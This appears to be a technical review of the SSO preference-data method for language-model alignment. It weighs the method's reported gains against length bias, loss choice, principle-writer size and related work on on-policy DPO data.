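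The correction removes much, but not all, of the advantage of long answers. When Dubois and colleagues told the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to give as much detail as possible, its corrected score rose from 30.2% to 33.8%. When they told it to be concise, the score fell to 21.6%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar effect for a DPO-trained model built on Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose corrected score ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on the length it was told to aim for. SSO's gain on Llama 3 Instruct, from 20.1% to 25.6%, is about as large as that range.

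Good principles often encourage longer answers. In the principle-writing prompt's third worked example, where a user asks for help with JavaScript, the good principle is to give manageable steps, relevant examples and answers to likely follow-up questions, and the bad one is to give "minimal and vague responses". PBAA's principles have the same tendency, so length is more likely to explain why both methods beat UltraFeedback than why SSO beats PBAA.

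SSO came out behind on the maths benchmark GSM8K with Qwen2 Instruct, and on IFEval with both instruct models. IFEval tests whether answers obey instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The subtraction example suggests one possible cause for the IFEval results. If good principles sometimes lead a model to explain itself when the user asked for a bare answer, training on the resulting pairs would reward it for ignoring that kind of instruction. Xiang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

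### Which parts of the generator's loss matter

The most informative test varies the choice of $y^o$ in $\mathcal{L}^-$. Xiang and colleagues also trained generators with the alternative they had decided against for the first version, which rewards the bad response itself under the bad principle. These generators should produce pairs with a wider quality gap, and therefore more accurate labels, but the policy model would almost never write the rejected responses.

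The alternative did worse on both models. The Llama 3 SFT model reached 31.8% with it, compared with 35.0% with the ordinary response, and the Qwen2 SFT model reached 38.6%, compared with 43.0%. These differences are larger than the usual variation between runs.

Training a generator with the alternative loss beat PBAA by 2.3 points on Llama 3 and 0.9 on Qwen2. Switching to the ordinary response added another 3.2 and 4.4 points. So more than half of SSO's lead over PBAA on Llama 3, and more than four fifths of it on Qwen2, came from what the generator learned to write under the bad principle. In the first version, the main argument for using $y^o$ was safety. When developers can discard the generator, the argument is that using $y^o$ produces data that train a better model.

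The evidence that the generator needs both $\mathcal{L}^+$ and $\mathcal{L}^-$ is weaker. Xiang and colleagues removed each in turn and tested the resulting policy models on benchmarks including Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries on which a judge model compares answers. The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard overlap, so the results on that benchmark don't establish that removing either one hurts performance.

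### Using the pairs to train reward models

Xiang and colleagues also trained reward models on SSO's pairs and tested them on RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). Each test item has two responses, and people have verified which one is better, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The reward model trained on SSO's pairs averaged 80.0, against 79.5 and 78.9 for the two baselines. The benchmark has just under 3,000 items, divided unevenly among four categories, and the sampling error of an average near 80 is roughly 0.8 points. Some of that error cancels when two models are tested on the same items, but a half-point lead is still too small to mean much.

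Xiang and colleagues also added SSO's pairs to an existing dataset of about 80,000 pairs, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had assembled for *Skywork-Reward*. This raised the average from 84.5 to 86.3. The whole gain came from the reasoning category, while scores in other categories fell.

The starting score of 84.5 is surprisingly low. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on their own Skywork data and it scored 92.5, or 93.1 after they removed prompts that overlapped with the benchmark. The first version of SSO reported 90.8 for training on the same data. The difference is greatest in reasoning, where Liu and colleagues' model scored 96.7. The Skywork data should be strong in that area, since about half of the pairs selected from its largest source were maths problems and another seventh were about coding. The published version's baseline therefore seems to have learned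 less from the data than it could have. SSO's pairs may have made up for that shortfall, in which case they would add less to a reward model that was already well trained.

Half of the reasoning score comes from code, where the reward model must prefer a correct program to one with a bug. The other half comes from maths, where it must prefer a correct human-written solution to a wrong one written by a language model. *AceMath* (2024) points out that the human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed, so a reward model can do well partly by recognizing the style. RewardMath is a harder test in which GPT-4 rewrites the correct solution and the reward model must prefer it to nine wrong ones. Most reward models scored about 30% or lower on it. A gain in RewardBench's reasoning category may therefore come partly from skill at telling human from machine writing.

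RewardBench has also become too easy to distinguish between good reward models. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes performance on it as close to saturation, and Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored about 20 points lower on their harder successor to the benchmark. They also found that a high score doesn't guarantee a good result in reinforcement learning, because a policy model can end up much worse if its reward model derives from a different family of models. This might favor a method like SSO, whose generator is a copy of the policy model, but only if the reward model comes from the same family too.

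## Do the experiments show why the method works?

Xiang and colleagues attribute SSO's results to the quality of its pairs, which they say are more accurate and more on-policy than PBAA's. They measured both properties, and the measurements mostly fit this description, but it is much harder to tell whether those properties caused the higher win rates.

### Measuring the pairs

For the first version, Xiang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the two responses in pairs generated while training the Llama 3.1 SFT model. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, because judges tend to favour one position. SSO's pairs stayed accurate over the three rounds, while PBAA's became less accurate. The timing supports their explanation. The model writes each round's pairs before training on them, so PBAA's labels were getting worse before the model collapsed in round three.

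For the published version, the researchers repeated the check on 200 queries, again with a GPT-4-class judge, and SSO's pairs again scored higher than PBAA's. They report the results only in a chart. With 200 queries and accuracy near 75%, each method's standard error is about 3 points, so a lead of less than roughly 8 points could be due to chance if the two samples were independent.

The judge is instructed, much as in AlpacaEval, to pick the better of two outputs "from a human perspective" for a leaderboard of language models. So "accuracy" here means how often an AlpacaEval-style judge would prefer the chosen response. This makes it a good predictor of AlpacaEval scores, but with the same biases, including the preference for long answers.

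Xiang and colleagues measured how on-policy the pairs were by averaging the per-token log-probability of each response given the plain query, then converting the average back to a probability. SSO's responses scored higher than PBAA's in both versions. In the first version, the loss partly trains for this, because gradients through the weight $W$ raise these same log-probabilities.

A higher score also doesn't always mean a more typical response. Suppose a model chooses between two words at each position, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Text sampled from the model scores about 0.51. Text that uses the likelier word every time scores 0.60, although sampling would almost never produce a long passage like that. A better test would compare the pairs' scores with those of the model's ordinary responses to the same queries, and count the pairs as on-policy if the scores were close.

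One result from the first version doesn't fit the explanation well. Xiang and colleagues describe their filtered dataset of about 50,000 pairs as accurate but relatively off-policy. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of its labels, was unsure about 17.5% and disagreed with 2%. The Llama 3.1 SFT model gained more from this dataset than from three rounds of SSO. This shows that a model can gain more from pairs that are less on-policy, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the two sets of pairs also differed in other ways, such as length.

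By contrast, when the published version tested what the generator should write under a bad principle, ordinary responses worked better than deliberately bad ones, even though they probably made the labels less accurate. The two results suggest that neither property is enough to predict how useful a set of pairs will be.

### How much depends on the loss

In the published version, Xiang and colleagues also trained policy models with IPO instead of DPO. The length-controlled win rates, in percent, were:

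| Starting model | Pairs | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 SFT | UltraFeedback | 22.0 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3 SFT | SSO | 35.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2 Instruct | UltraFeedback | 20.4 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2 Instruct | SSO | 36.5 | 28.4 |

On the Llama 3 SFT model, switching the loss from DPO to IPO improved the UltraFeedback result by 26.1 points, while keeping DPO and replacing UltraFeedback's pairs with SSO's improved it by only 13.0. Under IPO, SSO's lead over UltraFeedback shrinks to 3.3 points. On Qwen2 Instruct, SSO leads by 16.1 points under DPO but trails by 2.5 under IPO.

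UltraFeedback's pairs were the same under both losses, so their accuracy and source can't explain the change. Most likely, the DPO runs learned very little from these pairs, perhaps because the training settings suited them badly. If so, the large leads over annotated data in the published version's main results would depend as much on those settings as on SSO's pairs. But IPO doesn't always favour annotated data. In the first version, which mostly used IPO, three rounds of training on UltraFeedback badly damaged Qwen2 Instruct.

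### How much comes from the principle writer

SSO's lead over PBAA is a better test of the explanation, because both methods use contrastive principles and the policy model's own abilities. That lead depends heavily on which model writes the principles. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the 72-billion-parameter principle writer with a 3-billion-parameter model, SSO's lead fell from 5.5 points to 2.2 on the Llama 3 SFT model and from 5.3 to 2.4 on the Qwen2 SFT model. The smaller leads are close to the variation other researchers have found between random seeds.

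This makes it hard to accept the claim that SSO needs no external models. The claim was easier to defend for the first version, where people wrote the principles and the policy model chose among them. Xiang and colleagues were planning at the time to have the policy model write its own principles, and reported that preliminary experiments with generated principles had gone well. In the published version, a model nine or ten times the size of the ones being trained wrote them instead. That larger model had also been through its developer's preference training, so human preferences could reach the policy model through the principles even though nobody labelled the pairs.

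SSO still had an advantage, although a much smaller one, when a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the principles. That model is less than half the size of the policy models, so SSO can apparently work without help from a stronger model. Having each policy model write its own principles would test this directly.

### The missing control

SSO trains a generator to write something close to an ordinary response when it has the bad principle. A simpler method would have the policy model answer each query twice, once with the good principle and once with no principle, and use the second, ordinary answer as the rejected response. These rejected responses would be on-policy by construction, and the method would need neither bad principles nor a generator.

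Without this comparison, it is unclear what the generator adds. It might still be worth training, because its loss also makes the good response less likely under the bad principle. In the example of the flatmate who never washes up, the policy model might sometimes suggest a rota even when it is given no principle. The two responses in the simpler method would then be equally good. A trained generator should avoid the rota when given the bad principle, so the label would be right more often.

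There is also a mathematical reason to want this control. If the rejected response $y$ is a fresh sample from the current policy, the average gradient of its log-probability is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

At the start of DPO training, the same factor, 0.5, scales every pair's gradient. Pushing down every answer in proportion to how often the model gives it has no overall effect, because the probabilities must still sum to one. So if the two responses in a pair are sampled independently, the push against the rejected responses averages out, leaving ordinary imitation of the chosen responses.

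Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, extend this argument beyond the first step. They show that when the chosen responses are fixed, the rejected ones are freshly sampled from the model being trained, and $\beta$ is small, DPO is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. They also compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. On UltraFeedback queries, DPO reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and supervised fine-tuning reached 35.8%. On queries from Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0% and 18.7%.

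SSO doesn't quite meet the conditions of this result. The generator writes all the pairs before the final training begins, so the rejected responses become outdated as the policy model changes, and even at the start they only resemble ordinary responses. Still, the result could weaken the explanation, because as SSO's rejected responses get closer to perfectly on-policy, they may contribute less, and the method may amount more to teaching a model to answer as if it always had a good principle. Fine-tuning on the good responses alone would be an easy way to test this.

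### The quality of the chosen response

Pan and colleagues then tested whether the quality of the chosen response matters more than the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. They started from an 8-billion-parameter SFT model and used a reward model to score several responses to each UltraFeedback query. They used the scores to build sets of pairs in which they controlled both the quality of the chosen response and the gap. They averaged each result over three training runs.

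Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap between chosen and rejected responses roughly constant raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while holding the chosen responses fixed raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. In one of these fixed-response comparisons, the average gap grew from 1.34 to 4.51 on the reward model's scale, and the win rate rose from 28.4% to 29.2%.

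If the same were true of SSO, a consistent gap would matter much less than Xiang and colleagues suppose. Their gains could come from improvements in the chosen responses, since the generator's training also rewards it for writing the good response under the good principle. That would also fit the weaker results with a 3-billion-parameter principle writer, because vaguer good principles should make the chosen responses worse. Pair accuracy can't show which explanation is right, since a pair can have a correct label even if both responses are poor.

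But the findings don't transfer directly to SSO. Pan and colleagues took their chosen responses largely from other models, so these could be much better than anything the policy model would write. SSO's chosen responses come from a copy of the policy model, which limits how far their quality can vary. The experiments also tested the size of the gap and not whether the labels were right. Even the narrowest gaps averaged more than a point in favour of the chosen response, so they were small but reliable. SSO is meant to prevent a different problem, in which the gap closes so far that the labels become random.

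Another experiment supports the on-policy half of the explanation. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with pairs containing on-policy responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Replacing 20% gave 39.2%. With lower-quality chosen responses, the 10% mixture raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%, so on-policy data helped more when the chosen responses were already good.

The paper leaves some doubt about what changed in this experiment. The main text describes adding on-policy rejected responses. In the appendix, the model writes eight responses and a reward model selects the best, which replaces the original chosen response if it scores higher. If the researchers followed that procedure, some of the gain may have come from improvements in the chosen responses.

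### When on-policy pairs help

On-policy pairs don't help every model. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice...?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares on-policy and off-policy pairs by training three models on each kind with DPO. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, and each model generated its own on-policy pairs by answering every query twice. A small preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets so that differences in labelling would not affect the comparison.

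| Starting model | Before training | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr SFT (7B) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 SFT (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

On-policy pairs added 9.5 points to Llama 3 Instruct's length-controlled win rate, three times as much as off-policy pairs. Zephyr gained less from on-policy pairs (5.6 points) than from off-policy pairs (12.7 points), and on-policy pairs made Phi-2 slightly worse. But after Zephyr had trained on the off-policy pairs, a second round added 12.5 points with on-policy pairs and 3.0 with off-policy pairs.

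Sun and colleagues conclude that preference training has two stages. A weak model rarely writes a very good answer, so it learns little from comparing its own responses (on-policy pairs) and benefits more from varied examples. Once it can write good answers some of the time, on-policy pairs become more useful. To tell which stage a model has reached, Sun and colleagues use the preference model to compare its responses with those in the off-policy dataset. If the model's responses win more than half the time, they recommend on-policy pairs. This rule was right for most of the models they tested, but wrong for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own responses.

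Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3 Instruct. In the first round, these pairs added 5.4 points, almost exactly as much as Zephyr's own, so being on-policy was probably not the problem with Zephyr's pairs. They attribute the problem to a lack of variety, since both responses in a pair came from one model. Contrastive principles might help by making the two responses differ more. This could partly explain why PBAA worked so well on the SFT models in SSO's published version.

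Similarly, Xiang and colleagues say in the published version that on-policy data matters mainly for models that are already partly aligned. If SSO outperforms PBAA because its data is on-policy, its lead should then be larger on instruct models than on SFT models. But the leads they report are much larger on the SFT models.

The distinction between SFT and instruct models may be too crude for this prediction. The published version's SFT models started at about 20%, the level Zephyr had reached when on-policy pairs became more useful to it, so they may already have been in the later stage. The first version also includes a stronger Llama 3.1 SFT model, trained on the Infinity Instruct dataset, which rose from 37.5% to 50.0% over three rounds of SSO. It gained 12.5 points, compared with 8.6 for the weaker Llama 3.1 SFT model. SSO can therefore do well from a strong starting point, but its small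 leads over PBAA on the instruct models still need another explanation.

Sun and colleagues' figures also cast doubt on one of the published version's baselines. Xiang and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 20.1% and an uncorrected one of 13.2% for Llama 3 Instruct before training, and exactly the same two figures for the Qwen2 SFT model. Sun and colleagues measured 24.59% and 24.47% for Llama 3 Instruct. Differences in sampling or judging could account for some of the discrepancy, but two such different models are unlikely to match on both scores.

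If the true starting point was near Sun and colleagues' figure, SSO improved Llama 3 Instruct by about 1 point instead of 5.5, while PBAA and UltraFeedback, which both scored 23.8%, made it slightly worse. The comparison between the three methods would not change.

The same study gives another reason to suspect that UltraFeedback was a poor baseline under DPO. UltraFeedback's pairs, relabelled by PairRM, raised Zephyr's score by 12.7 points, but they barely helped either SFT model in SSO's published version. Zephyr had more room to improve because it started from a lower score. However, Pan and colleagues also gained at least 8.6 points whenever they used DPO on UltraFeedback queries, even with their weakest set of pairs.

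### Limitations and later methods

Xiang and colleagues write that SSO is limited by its extra computation and its dependence on principles. In the first version, the extra computation comes from $G$, which repeats some of the comparisons with the reference model. The dependence on principles restricts SSO to tasks where an instruction can change the quality of an answer. For example, telling a model to reason correctly won't produce a good response to a problem it can't solve. They also call $G$ and $W$ too simple and expect better designs to improve the results.

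Later methods for self-generated preference data have mostly gone back to having the model judge its own responses. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the model also writes the queries. It plays a range of personas to vary the queries, answers them, and evaluates its answers to make preference pairs. The method therefore doesn't need UltraFeedback's queries, but the model's judgement limits the quality of the labels. The temporal self-rewarding method of Wang and colleagues, which addresses the shrinking gap between chosen and rejected responses, also relies on self-grading.

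In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with 2,000 human-labelled pairs, about a thirtieth of the usual number, and then have the policy model rank its own responses to new prompts over three rounds. Because some of these rankings will be wrong, they train the model to do well even under the worst distribution of implicit-reward gaps within a set distance $\epsilon$ of the observed one.

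Chu and colleagues prove that if the reward gaps can take any value, the worst-case loss is the ordinary DPO loss plus $\epsilon$. Adding a constant doesn't change the gradient, so the model would learn the same thing as it does from DPO. Any protection against wrong labels must therefore come from the practical algorithm, which limits the range of the gaps and reweights the pairs.
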